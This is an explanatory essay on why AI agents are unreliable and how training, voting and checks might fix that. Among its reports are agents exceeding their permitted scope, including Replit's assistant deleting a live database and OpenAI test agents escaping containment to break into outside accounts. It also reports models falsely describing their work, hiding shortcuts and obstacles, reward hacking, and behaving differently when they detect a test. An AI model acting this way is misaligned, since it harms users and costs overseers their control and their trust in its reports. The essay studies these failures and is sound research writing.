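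Lawyers in many countries have since made the same mistake. Premise 3 is plainly false for these citations, which are easy to check, but the errors got through because nobody checked. Here too, the person who skips the check suffers only some of the harm. A more accurate model wouldn't necessarily solve this. If a model invented one case in 1,000 instead of one in ten, lawyers would have even less reason to check, and any case it did invent would be more likely to reach a judge.

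In July 2025, Replit's coding assistant deleted a live database before anyone could check its work. Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was using the assistant to build an application and had given it instructions that the deletion violated. The database held records on more than 1,200 company executives. The assistant then told Lemkin that he could not restore the data, but he did.

The false report could have done the user more harm than the deletion, since believing it would have meant giving up on data that was still recoverable. Replit's chief executive apologised, and the company began to keep development databases separate from live ones. This made similar mistakes less harmful but did not improve the model. The incident doesn't show how often such failures happen, because it is one session among a very large number and the uneventful ones don't make the news.

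### Unreliable does not mean harmless

AI agents can do more harm than the word "useless" suggests, as an incident in July 2026 showed. OpenAI was testing how well its agents could carry out cyberattacks, in what should have been a closed environment. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, the agents got out, broke into outside accounts while trying to complete their assignment, and gained access to the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. OpenAI paused some of its model development for two weeks, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra*.

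These agents were unreliable in the sense that mattered to OpenAI, because they didn't stay where they were supposed to, but they were also very good at breaking into computers. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, told reporters in September that a model can become very good at achieving a goal and still act against what the person intended. People who argue that unreliable AI is useless tend to overlook this combination, because their standard examples are agents that fail at what they attempt.

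An agent that is too inconsistent for daily work can still be dangerous, because an intrusion has to succeed only once. People who rely on an agent every day need it to succeed nearly every time, so the relevant measure for them is pass^k, the chance that all k attempts succeed. For intrusions, it is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt to get into a system has a 10% chance of success, and the attempts are independent, an agent has a 99.5% chance of getting in at least once over 50 attempts.

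The incident happened in a test that invited the agents to attack things, so it cannot be used to estimate how often an office assistant would do the same. It does show that an agent's failure can harm people who never chose to use the agent. Such harm can far outweigh the value of the agent's work, which would make an unreliable general AI worse than useless.

### The model that OpenAI withheld

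On 28 September, two months after the break-in, OpenAI said that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, an update due in October, because it judged the model not dependable enough to sell. It had released GPT-6 Astra at the start of September, and described it as better than an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, at respecting security boundaries and staying within its authorised scope.

In internal tests, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra was more capable on complex tasks than its predecessor but worse at keeping to the limits that users set. Digital Trends reports that it would carry on with a task without asking for permission, and sometimes turned to outside tools or services even when that could be unsafe. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that it also showed more of what OpenAI calls deceptive behaviour, and that in some tests it did not accurately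 disclose what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation".

GPT-6.1 Astra was less prone than earlier models to "model laziness", the habit of stopping before the job is done. Jain described a difficult balance between keeping an agent within its permitted scope and letting it push through obstacles. An agent that gives up at every obstacle will leave a lot of work unfinished, but training it to persist may also teach it to look for unauthorised ways around obstacles. If so, fixing the false reports of finished work that Greenblatt complained about could make agents more likely to exceed their permitted scope, unless developers also train them to stay within it at the same time.

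This is the closest recorded case to the argument's conclusion, in that OpenAI judged a cleverer model not worth releasing because it was less reliable. But OpenAI already had GPT-6 Astra on the market, so it had reason to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra even if the update was merely a worse choice than the existing model. Regulators were also investigating the Hugging Face break-in, so another accident would have been unusually damaging. OpenAI did put the smaller GPT-6.1 Sol on sale.

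GPT-6.2 Astra followed on 17 November. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) describes the time in between as a period for establishing stronger safeguards, and says OpenAI had only recently resumed training its most capable systems, after cutting off their internet access. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* emphasises quality and price. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional work, the model scored 5.2 points more than GPT-6 Astra at less than a third of the cost.

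OpenAI claims much less progress on the faults that had stopped GPT-6.1. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a newsletter's review of the safety documents, quotes the company's summary. It says the new models performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, which check whether a model does what its developers and users intend, but were "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work". OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) discusses this under the heading "Blocker Deception". The comparison is with GPT-6 Astra, so it doesn't show how much of GPT-6.1's problem OpenAI fixed. Many of the changes the company lists, such as wider monitoring for misbehaviour and stronger containment during training and testing, are to the model's surroundings rather than to the model itself.

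By OpenAI's own account, its models got better at staying within scope with GPT-6, got worse with GPT-6.1 and returned to about the earlier level with GPT-6.2, while honest reporting slipped. Ability rose with each release. This gives some support to premise 1, because it shows that a more capable model can be less reliable. It doesn't show that this must happen, and the evidence covers only three releases from one company in a single autumn.

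Tests may make models look more reliable than they are. OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognising when it was being tested, and a model that behaves well because it detects signs of a test may behave differently in actual use. In September, OpenAI had already added a caution to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that not observing failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

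Outside evidence on GPT-6.2 Astra is mixed. The security company Gray Swan measured how often models resort to reward hacking. GPT-6.2 Astra did so in 0.8% of cases across 25 scenarios, the lowest rate listed in Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 came next with 4.1%, while Grok 4.7 reached 50.9% and Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8%. Rates for models on sale in the same month thus differed by a factor of nearly 80, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that all language models inherently have a fixed amount of this behaviour.

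Yet some experienced users disliked the model that did best. 极客公园's *跑分狂飙，实测翻车，刚发的GPT-6.2暴露了OpenAI的软肋* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, collects their reactions. The entrepreneur Matt Shumer called GPT-6.2 Astra basically unusable eight minutes after its launch, so unless he had early access, he had barely tried it. Ethan Mollick, a Wharton professor who is usually patient with new models, found it very unstable and strange. The model had just come second in Artificial Analysis's overall ranking. A handful of first impressions can't outweigh systematic tests, but the developers' complaints included poor communication, which is close to the fault OpenAI itself had reported.

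## Training models to be more reliable

Developers choose what they reward in training, so they can change it. Kalai and colleagues blame confabulation partly on scoring that rewards guessing. Ryan Greenblatt suspects that training taught his agents to make unfinished work look finished because graders couldn't tell it from finished work. If they are right, better rewards should reduce both faults. Researchers have tested several such changes, mostly on small open models. The results weaken premise 1 for mathematics and for questions like those used in training, but much less for obscure facts, where models confabulate most.

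### Penalising wrong answers

Under right-or-wrong marking, a guess can win a point but never lose one, so guessing always pays. Kalai and colleagues propose that tests state a confidence threshold, *t*, in their instructions and mark accordingly. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns nothing, and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points. A model with a probability *q* of being right can then expect to earn

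*q* − (1 − *q*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) = (*q* − *t*)/(1 − *t*)

points by answering. This is positive only when *q* is greater than *t*, so answering pays only above the stated threshold. If *t* is 0.75, a wrong answer costs 3 points. A model that is 80% likely to be right gains 0.2 points on average by answering, and one that is 70% likely to be right loses 0.2. If *t* is 0.9, the penalty is 9 points. If *t* is zero, the penalty disappears and the test rewards guessing again.

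The formula for when unchecked work is worth having gives the same threshold. If a mistake does three times as much harm as a right answer does good, the user should want only answers in which the model is more than 75% confident.

Some tests already penalise wrong answers, though they don't state a confidence threshold that varies. The AA-Omniscience index subtracts wrong answers from right ones, so answering improves a model's expected score only if it is more than 50% likely to be right. In Artificial Analysis's overall ranking of models, accuracy on this test counts twice as much as avoiding hallucination. With these weights, a model that gets 60% of the questions right and abstains on the rest would benefit from answering one more only if its confidence were above about 56%. A developer who wants a high ranking therefore has some reason to discourage wild guesses.

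Kalai and colleagues think a few such tests can't outweigh the many that reward guessing, so they want to change how the main tests are marked. They cite the 2025 AI Index, an annual report on the field, which noted that hallucination tests "have struggled to gain traction".

Developers of commercial models rarely publish their training rewards, so outsiders have to infer from a model's behaviour whether its training penalised wrong answers. For example, Gemini 4 Argon's very low hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience suggests that Google trained it to abstain when unsure.

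Researchers who used the rule in training had trouble at first. Some set a single fixed penalty, which suits only users who weigh mistakes the same way. Another group put a different threshold in each prompt and applied the matching penalty, but the threshold had no effect on the model's answers. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He et al., 2026) traced this failure to a routine step in the training algorithm.

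The algorithm, GRPO, has the model answer each question several times. It rates each answer by subtracting the group's average reward from the answer's reward and dividing the result by the group's standard deviation. Suppose half the answers to a question are right and half are wrong. With a threshold of 0.5, the rewards are 1 and −1, the average is 0 and the standard deviation is 1, so the ratings are +1 and −1. With a threshold of 0.9, the rewards are 1 and −9, the average is −4 and the standard deviation is 5, which gives the same ratings. The division therefore removes the difference between a mild penalty and a severe one. Some of the difference remains when a group contains right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, but such groups were rare.

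The ByteDance researchers and their university colleagues left out the division. Questions with very high thresholds would then have dominated, because the penalty grows without limit as *t* approaches 1, so they gradually scaled down the rewards for those questions during training. Scaling all the rewards for a question by the same positive number doesn't change whether answering it increases the expected reward.

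A model with 4 billion parameters then learned to follow the threshold. Across eight tests, raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the share of questions it declined from about 19% to 49%, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%. On a 100-question exam, it would go from about 55 right answers and 26 wrong ones to about 41 right and 10 wrong. Losing 14 right answers to avoid 16 wrong ones would be worthwhile if mistakes have serious consequences, but not if the user only wants ideas. The 81% accuracy is still well short of the 90% target set by the highest threshold.

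The training reduced the model's accuracy only slightly. When it had to answer every question, it got 57.4% right, compared with 58.2% for a model trained in the ordinary way.

The results depended heavily on the subject. On AIME, a difficult mathematics contest, a 30-billion-parameter model with ordinary training fell an average of 22 percentage points short of the requested accuracy. The new training eliminated this shortfall and, at low thresholds, removed many wrong answers but almost no right ones. On a version of SimpleQA, which asks about obscure facts, the shortfall was still about 37 points after the new training. The model scored better on a measure that penalises wrong answers, so it was declining more questions, but the answers it still gave were hardly more likely to be right.

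He and colleagues explain that errors on such tests more often come from missing knowledge, which gives the method less information to use. But a user most needs a model to abstain when it lacks the knowledge. Both of their models initially knew at most 10% of the answers, so the results may not apply to models that know much more.

### Rewarding honest confidence

Instead of abstaining, a model can answer every question and state how confident it is, so that the user decides which answers to rely on. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model to do this with the formula

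reward = *c* − (*q* − *c*)²

Here *c* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *q* is the model's stated confidence. The squared term is the Brier score, a standard measure of forecast accuracy.

A right answer stated with 90% confidence gets a reward of 0.99, and a wrong one gets −0.81. If the model has only a 30% chance of being right, its average reward is −0.27 if it states 90% confidence and 0.09 if it states 30%. The average reward is highest when the model states its true probability of being right, *p*, and is then *p* − *p*(1 − *p*), or *p*². Because *p*² rises with *p*, the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

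Other formulas that look just as reasonable can train a model to give wrong answers on purpose. Without the first term, a model could get a perfect score by giving a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence. A logarithmic penalty, another common way to score forecasts, causes the same problem even if right answers still earn a point. An honest attempt with a 30% chance of success then scores about −0.31 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with almost no confidence scores about zero. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, call this "confidence reward hacking" and show that it can happen on practical datasets.

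Tan and colleagues also show that rewards for honest confidence and penalties for wrong answers follow from the same principle. Stating 70% confidence amounts to answering at any threshold below 70% and abstaining at any threshold above it. Averaging a scaled version of the abstention rule over all thresholds gives half of Damani and colleagues' reward, so the two formulas encourage the same behaviour.

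Damani and colleagues trained their model on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the necessary paragraphs so that the model would sometimes have good reason to be unsure. The table compares training with their reward to ordinary right-or-wrong training. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy. For discrimination, 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance.

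| Test | Training | Accuracy | Calibration error | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| HotpotQA | Calibration reward | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 |
| Six unfamiliar tests | None of this training | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Six unfamiliar tests | Right-or-wrong reward | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Six unfamiliar tests | Calibration reward | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

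After ordinary training, the model's stated confidence was unrelated to whether its answers were right. The calibration reward made that confidence informative, with almost no loss of accuracy.

The habit carried over only partly to unfamiliar tests. With a calibration error of 0.21, for example, a model might state 77% confidence on a set of questions and get 56% of them right. Damani and colleagues acknowledge that the error on new kinds of task is often still high, and that the model can be highly confident in several answers that contradict each other. A firm would therefore have to measure the model's calibration on the firm's own tasks before relying on it.

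The method also made answers longer, raising the average from 92 to 249 tokens per HotpotQA question, mostly because the model wrote out an analysis of its uncertainty. Telling it to skip the analysis reduced the average to 113 tokens, and the calibration error was still only 0.09. Asking the ordinarily trained model to analyse its uncertainty only reduced its error from 0.37 to 0.34, so the reward accounted for most of the improvement.

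On harder problems, the calibration reward can greatly reduce accuracy. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) applied it to a model with 8 billion parameters, which scored 32.8% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 40.0% after ordinary training. On one set of programming problems, accuracy was 26.7% instead of 32.0%. They also prove, under some simplifying assumptions, that in an overconfident model the adjustments that improve accuracy conflict with those that improve calibration.

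They avoided most of this conflict by splitting each response into two parts. The reward for being right adjusts only how the model produces its reasoning and answer, and the reward for honest confidence adjusts only how it produces the confidence score at the end. They also changed the target for that score, so that it depends partly on whether the answer was right and partly on how many of the model's other attempts at the same question were right. The results of those other attempts are a steadier guide to how hard the question is for the model.

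With these changes, accuracy on the AIME was 41.6%. Calibration error was 0.19, down from 0.52 after ordinary training, and discrimination rose from 0.56 to 0.91. The AIME has only 30 problems a year, so its results are noisy. But across five mathematics tests, Ma and colleagues' method was 4.3 percentage points more accurate than Damani and colleagues', with slightly better calibration. Both the training and the tests were in mathematics, so the results don't show whether the gains carry over to other subjects.

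### Calibration without discrimination

A trained model can be well calibrated and still give its user no idea which answers to check, like the imaginary agent that reported 90% confidence on every task. Ma and colleagues' experiments show that better discrimination between right and wrong answers can also come with much worse calibration. They trained one version of their model to predict only how often its attempts at a question succeeded, and another to predict only whether each single answer was right. On the 2025 AIME, the first version had better discrimination (0.84 against 0.72) but a far higher calibration error (0.43 against 0.14).

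For someone deciding which work to check, the first version may well be better, because poor calibration is easier to correct than poor discrimination. If a model's answers at 95% confidence are right 60% of the time, its user can read 95% as 60%. Adjusting the number doesn't help the user choose which answers to check if the model gives right and wrong answers the same confidence.

### Looking inside the model

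Researchers can also estimate confidence from a model's internal activity, without relying on what it states. Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) gives one reason to think this could work. The paper traced the internal activity of Claude 3.5 Haiku and found that, by default, the model declined to answer questions about people. Internal features that responded to familiar names suppressed this default. Artificially activating such features for an invented person led the model to make up an answer about him.

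This mechanism can fail when a model recognises a name but hasn't learned the requested fact. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Haiku named one he didn't write. This kind of failure may explain why the models Fan and colleagues tested had more trouble with real, obscure things than with made-up ones. The tracing covered a few examples in one small, now-obsolete model, so it doesn't show how much confabulation arises this way.

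A simple detector has given mixed results. Damani and colleagues fitted a linear probe, a formula that weights and adds up the model's internal values, to the last layer of their ordinarily trained model. On HotpotQA it reduced calibration error from 0.37 to 0.10, but discrimination rose only from 0.50 to 0.55. The probe's confidence estimates roughly matched the model's overall accuracy but did little to separate right answers from wrong ones. In a separate experiment on mathematics, discrimination was 0.65, but on unfamiliar tests it was again close to chance.

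They also trained a second model, as large as the first, to judge the first model's answers. On mathematics, the second model's discrimination was 0.78, better than the 0.67 from the calibration reward. On unfamiliar tests it dropped to 0.55, below the calibration reward's 0.60. The second model also takes extra compute to train and run.

Ma and colleagues tried a small network that used statistics on their model's generated tokens. On the 2024 AIME its discrimination was 0.64, worse than the 0.74 they got from the probability the model gave its own response. They conclude that ordinary training badly distorts the model's internal representation. The experiment is weak evidence for this conclusion, because the network used token statistics rather than the model's internal activity.

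Detecting a false fact from a model's internal activity seems to be much harder than detecting a loop, which Duan and colleagues did almost perfectly. Loops have a recognisable form whatever the subject, but a confabulation detector has to determine whether the model has learned a particular fact. The simple probe seems to have picked up features of its training questions instead. Better detectors may exist, since Damani and colleagues cite research in which internal activity revealed errors that the output did not. They would be most useful to developers, because customers of closed models usually can't see the internal activity.

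### Training models to admit shortcuts

Greenblatt's agents often knew that they had skipped part of a task but didn't mention it until he asked. Confidence scores don't address this problem.

In *Beyond the Black Box*, Siegel and Turpin describe how Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests to AI developers, tried to train models to admit such things. The researchers added hints to questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor believes the answer is A, and rewarded the models for following the hints even when they were wrong. The models learned to follow the hints, and usually wrote reasoning that justified the answer without mentioning the hint. Models with extra training in acknowledging the influence of hints also learned to follow them, but almost always said so.

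This training doesn't stop the misbehaviour, so someone still has to read the admissions and redo the work. But it makes checking easier, which weakens premise 3. For example, if an agent reports which 11 of 80 files it read, its user knows that the other 69 still need attention.

The researchers gave the method a fairly easy test, because they planted the hints and always knew what the model should admit. After the extra training, the model also admitted to using kinds of hints that the training had not included. In a real project, nobody has a list of the available shortcuts, so it is hard to reward a model for admitting every one it used. And an agent that has lost the record of what it did can't admit to it, even if its training has made it honest.

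### Training choices and reward hacking

Reward hacking rates in commercial models range from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, which suggests that training choices have a large effect on this behaviour. The security company Gray Swan (2026) measured these rates and launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker, which has 17 tests, on 1 December. In the reward hacking test, models from OpenAI and Anthropic took the first seven places, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*.

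Small differences among the best models probably mean little. Gray Swan's announcement gives rates of 0.7% to 9.5% for five OpenAI and Anthropic models. GPT-6.2 Astra, which press reports put first, isn't among them, and one of the five seems to have done slightly better. The gap between these models and those above 50% is far too large to be explained by such inconsistencies between sources.

The best results cluster in two companies, which suggests that something about how those companies train their models is responsible for the gap. Neither a model's size nor whether it is open or closed explains the gap well. GPT-6.1 Sol is among the five with low rates, though it is smaller than OpenAI's Astra models. Several open models did badly, but UA.News reports even higher rates for two closed ones, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.7.

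Training tasks are a likely cause of unreliable behaviour. NIST, the US government's standards agency, notes that developers using reinforcement learning must design tasks carefully, or models will learn unintended solutions that earn a high reward. For example, if a model can pass a coding task by editing the tests, training will reward it for doing so.

More direct evidence comes from comparing models that began as the same model. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, gave 13 models multi-step tasks with tempting shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step or tampering with the code that marks the work. The rate at which models took shortcuts ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, and varied sharply with the style of post-training. Thaman also compared R1-Zero with DeepSeek-V3, which had a lower rate. Both began as the same base model, but DeepSeek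 trained R1-Zero further with reinforcement learning alone, so the difference in their rates must come from what DeepSeek did after pretraining.

The Gray Swan results can't show how much of the gap between companies has the same cause. A more capable agent may cheat less because it can more often do the task properly. It may also be better at noticing a test, as OpenAI found with GPT-6.2 Astra. Gray Swan also runs private evaluations for AI developers, so some developers may have had more practice with its kind of test. Gray Swan says it pays for its public tests itself and keeps full editorial control over the findings.

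Low rates of one fault don't guarantee low rates of another. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon did best at resisting prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads. Attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 2.3% of the time against Argon and 2.5% against Carbon, compared with 94.3% against an open model from Nvidia. So Google can train or protect its models against this kind of failure, even though its Flash model did very badly on another.

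The same can happen within a single model. GPT-6.2 Astra rarely cheated on Gray Swan's test but was worse than GPT-6 Astra at reporting obstacles. A developer that trains only against cheating on tests may still produce an agent whose reports users have to check.

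## Building dependable systems from undependable models

Developers can also leave a model as it is and build a more dependable system around it. Engineers have long done this with other unreliable parts. Satellites, for example, often carry three computers that do the same calculation, and the system uses the majority result, so it still works if one computer fails. If the same approach works for agents, premise 1 could be false of the systems people use even if it is true of every language model.

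### Voting

The mathematician John von Neumann worked out the theory in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (1952), a set of lectures published in 1956. He imagined networks of simple logic components that each give the wrong output with a small fixed probability. One of his examples is a memory circuit that stores a bit by passing it round a loop. If the bit has a 1% chance of flipping on each pass, the chance that it is correct after 100 passes is only 57%, compared with 50% for a random guess.

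His remedy was to build three copies of a network, give them the same input and take the majority output. If each copy errs with probability η, independently of the others, the majority is wrong only when at least two copies are:

majority error = 3η² − 2η³

When each copy errs 1% of the time, the majority errs about 0.03% of the time. But if the component that counts the votes also errs 1% of the time, the whole network errs more than 1% of the time, because a network can't be more reliable than its last component. Von Neumann got around this limit by sending every signal along a bundle of many lines. Agents mostly avoid it because an ordinary program can count their votes almost without error. The limit applies again if a language model has to judge whether two differently worded answers mean the same thing.

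Independence is harder to achieve. Von Neumann assumed it for simplicity and called dependent faults more realistic. Copies of one model had the same training, so they may share a misconception. If a shared misconception causes all their errors, the three copies are wrong at the same time and the majority still errs 1% of the time. If it causes a tenth of their errors, the majority errs about 0.12% of the time, four times as often as with full independence.

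Voting therefore reduces variance but not bias. If the two imaginary agents that succeed on 90% of tasks each took the majority answer from three runs, agent B, whose errors are random, would rise to about 97%, but agent A would still fail the same ten tasks in 100. Voting makes results worse where a model is usually wrong. If a model gets a yes-or-no question right 40% of the time, the majority of three runs is right only 35% of the time.

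Voting also requires answers that can match. Three runs can calculate the same figure for a tax bill, but three market analyses will never be identical.

### A million steps without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) applied voting to the Towers of Hanoi. In this puzzle, the player must move a stack of different-sized disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves needed, so 20 disks take 1,048,575 moves.

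Researchers at Apple had already tried the puzzle on the leading reasoning models of early 2025, which did well with up to five or six disks and then failed completely. *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, in Communications of the ACM, quotes Iman Mirzadeh, who co-led the study, as saying that giving a model the solution procedure didn't help.

Meyerson and colleagues also supplied the procedure, but asked each agent for only one move. The agent received the rules, the previous move and the current position. If the previous move had not involved the smallest disk, the agent had to move that disk one peg clockwise. Otherwise it had to make the only legal move that didn't involve the smallest disk. It then wrote the move and the new position, which went to the next agent.

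Several agents answered each step, until one answer was three votes ahead of every other. Suppose that a single agent is right with probability *p* and that only one wrong answer competes with the right one. With a required lead of *k* votes, the right answer wins with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)ᵏ)

If an agent errs once in 1,000 steps, it has practically no chance of completing the puzzle alone. Requiring an answer to lead by two votes cuts the error rate to about one in a million and raises the chance of a perfect run to 35%. Requiring a lead of three cuts the error rate to about one in a billion and raises the chance to 99.9%. The system used GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model that was far from the best at the time, and completed the puzzle without an error.

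The system also discarded any answer that was malformed or longer than 750 tokens, and asked the model again. Answers of up to about 700 tokens were wrong roughly once in 1,000 times, and longer ones about once in ten. In one long answer, the model treated a disk as movable even though another was on top of it. It therefore listed three legal moves where the procedure allows one, and repeated its reasoning until it reached the length limit. Long answers were too rare to affect the average error rate much, but discarding them reduced the number of steps on which the first two votes were both wrong. Such shared errors are the main threat to a vote. The format check could also catch some wrong answers, since it rejected any position with a missing or duplicated disk.

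One step needed 18 votes. In the sample answers that Meyerson and colleagues published for it, two agents mistook the bottom disk of a stack for the top one and proposed the same illegal move. The system counted their votes separately because they gave different resulting positions. The right answer won, but the case shows that a misreading can recur even on a very simple step.

With one move per agent, the cost is proportional to *s* × ln *s*, where *s* is the number of steps. At this scale, doubling the length of a task multiplies the cost by only about 2.1. Von Neumann's design grows in the same way, replacing *n* perfect components with a number of faulty ones proportional to *n* log *n* (Gacs and Reif, 1988). But giving each agent more moves quickly becomes unaffordable, because two answers count as the same vote only if every move matches. If agents were right 99% of the time on each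 move and had to make 1,000 moves each, the puzzle would cost more than 10,000 times as much.

A program of a few lines can solve this puzzle perfectly, so nobody needs a million agents for it. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge this and say that they wanted to test whether models could carry out a known plan, not whether they could come up with one. Even for that test, the puzzle suits their method unusually well, because all the steps are of the same kind and about equally hard. The researchers also knew the correct answer to every step, so they could measure the error rate in advance and choose the required lead to suit it. A company that asks agents to find out why sales have fallen has no procedure to give them, and each step depends on what they found in the last one.

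In a preliminary experiment, Meyerson and colleagues had agents work out the steps themselves. Some agents proposed ways to split a multiplication into simpler parts, and others voted on the proposals. The system multiplied pairs of five-digit numbers correctly every time, and pairs of six-digit numbers about 95% of the time. But multiplication has exact answers and is easy to split into parts, so this doesn't show that the method would work for an investigation. Meyerson and colleagues say it is an open question whether some important problems can't be split up this way.

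### Splitting a task without checking the parts

Some everyday work is hard to split between agents even though it follows known rules. *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination* (2026), a pilot study of how finely to divide decisions about value added tax, points out that one wrong classification can distort later reasoning about jurisdiction, rate and exemptions. Handing work from one agent to another can also introduce errors, so the study doesn't assume that more agents will do better.

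In *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) are more confident about splitting tasks. They tested ten open models on 396 tasks in software engineering, web research and document processing that would take a person from under five minutes to over two hours. They planned for each model to try every task three times in each of two setups, and completed 23,392 runs. In the standard setup, the average success rate fell from 76.3% on the shortest tasks to 52.1% on the longest.

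The researchers call splitting long tasks the most effective way to improve reliability, and estimate that it would raise success rates by 13.1 percentage points for DeepSeek V3 and 41.5 for Qwen3 30B. However, they never ran the split tasks. They calculated the gains by subtracting each model's success rate on the longest tasks from its rate on the shortest, which assumes that a long task split into short pieces would succeed as often as one short piece.

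Splitting a long task into short pieces doesn't make a model more dependable without retries, because every piece has to succeed. DeepSeek V3 completed 92.9% of the shortest tasks. If its failures were independent, it would complete three such tasks in a row about 80% of the time, which is no better than the 79.8% it achieved on the longest tasks without splitting. Under the same assumption, a two-hour task split into 24 five-minute pieces would succeed only 17% of the time.

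If a perfect check showed which pieces had failed, and the model could try each piece up to three times, the success rate for all 24 pieces would be 99%. Nearly all the benefit of splitting a task therefore comes from checking and retrying the pieces.

In the second setup, the agent could save notes, which the software added to its instructions at every turn. No model did better with the notes on tasks of half an hour or more. Khanal and colleagues classify six models as worse and four as unchanged. The division is somewhat arbitrary, since a drop of 0.03 in the score for partial completion counts as "unchanged" for DeepSeek V3 but "worse" for GLM-4.5 Air. Kimi K2.5 had the largest drop, from 0.85 to 0.71.

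Khanal and colleagues think the notes used up steps and space. The test's rules made this a bigger problem, because each run was limited to 120,000 input tokens and the notes counted towards that limit every time the model reread them. The result is good evidence against relying on a simple notebook, but a system that kept fewer notes or had a higher limit might do better.

### What different checks catch

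If an agent gets 1% of its steps wrong, catching and fixing nine in ten of those errors raises its chance of completing 100 steps from 37% to about 90%. This is true whether the agent catches the errors itself or a separate check does. A second check that catches 90% of the remaining errors would raise the chance to 99%, but one that misses the same errors as the first would add nothing.

| Check | Catches | Misses |
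|---|---|---|
| Tests | Wrong results in the cases they cover | Faults in all other cases |
| Formal proof | Any violation of the stated requirements | Requirements that are wrong or incomplete |
| Retrieval with source checking | Invented sources and claims that a source doesn't support | Errors in the source, omissions and bad conclusions from true facts |
| A second model as judge | Many kinds of error, including errors in prose | Errors that both models make, and falsehoods that sound convincing |

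Tests are quick and can run after every change, but they have to be out of the agent's reach, or it may edit them.

A formal proof covers every possible case, and a simple program can check it line by line. But if someone asks for a sorting program and requires only a proof that its output is always in ascending order, a program that always returns an empty list would qualify. Nobody specified that the output must contain the same items as the input. Most office work has no requirements precise enough for a formal proof.

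A model that can search for sources still needs its claims checked against them, because the models Fan and colleagues tested often misreported sources they had found. A separate check has to open each source and compare it with the claim, as the automated judge in those tests did. That judge sometimes disagreed with human checkers, so it would be a useful filter but would let some errors through.

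A second model can check almost anything, including work that nobody can write a test for. But it may share the first model's misconceptions or be persuaded to accept a mistake. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026), a mathematical study of how agents can check one another, leaves general debate between models out of its main theory partly because their messages can be persuasive and confidently wrong.

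Checking only the final answer is also not enough. *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) reports that 36.9% of successful runs by research agents contained errors along the way. This check would pass those runs, although the same errors might do damage in another run. But rejecting every run with an error would discard many correct answers.

### Where errors enter and what could reach them

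Developers need to know where failures begin so they can decide where to put checks. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) looked for the earliest fault that led to failure in each of 95 failed runs by six multi-agent systems. Most of the tasks involved answering questions, and a few involved programming.

In the runs where the timing could be measured, the fault typically occurred less than a fifth of the way through. In 42% of the 95 runs, the fault was a bad decision by an agent that had adequate information, and in 26% it was a fabrication, such as results for a search that never took place. The failure often became visible much later, after other agents had relied on the mistake.

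In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence of the error before the run failed, but in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. One agent assigned to verify a list of gyms noted that the distances were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified. Adding a verifier does little good if it ignores the evidence, and Wang and colleagues found incorrect verifications in 44 of the 95 runs.

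They also judged which safeguards could have seen and reached each fault. A run can count towards several safeguards.

| Safeguard | Failed runs it could have reached |
|---|---|
| Independent judge that reads the unused evidence | 74% |
| Requirements and limits fixed at the start | 67% |
| Checking beliefs against the real files, pages or systems | 43% |
| Rules for ending a stalled run | 40% |
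| A recorded source for every stored fact | 38% |
| Human review | 33% |
| Tests | 21% |

These figures show where a safeguard could have helped but not how often it would have, because Wang and colleagues did not rerun any task with a safeguard in place. They also looked only at failures, so the figures leave out false alarms, and a judge that rejected everything would appear to catch every fault. Tests probably score low because few of the tasks involved programming. Claude annotated the failures, and no human has checked its labels so far, so the high figure for model judges partly reflects one model's estimate of what another could do.

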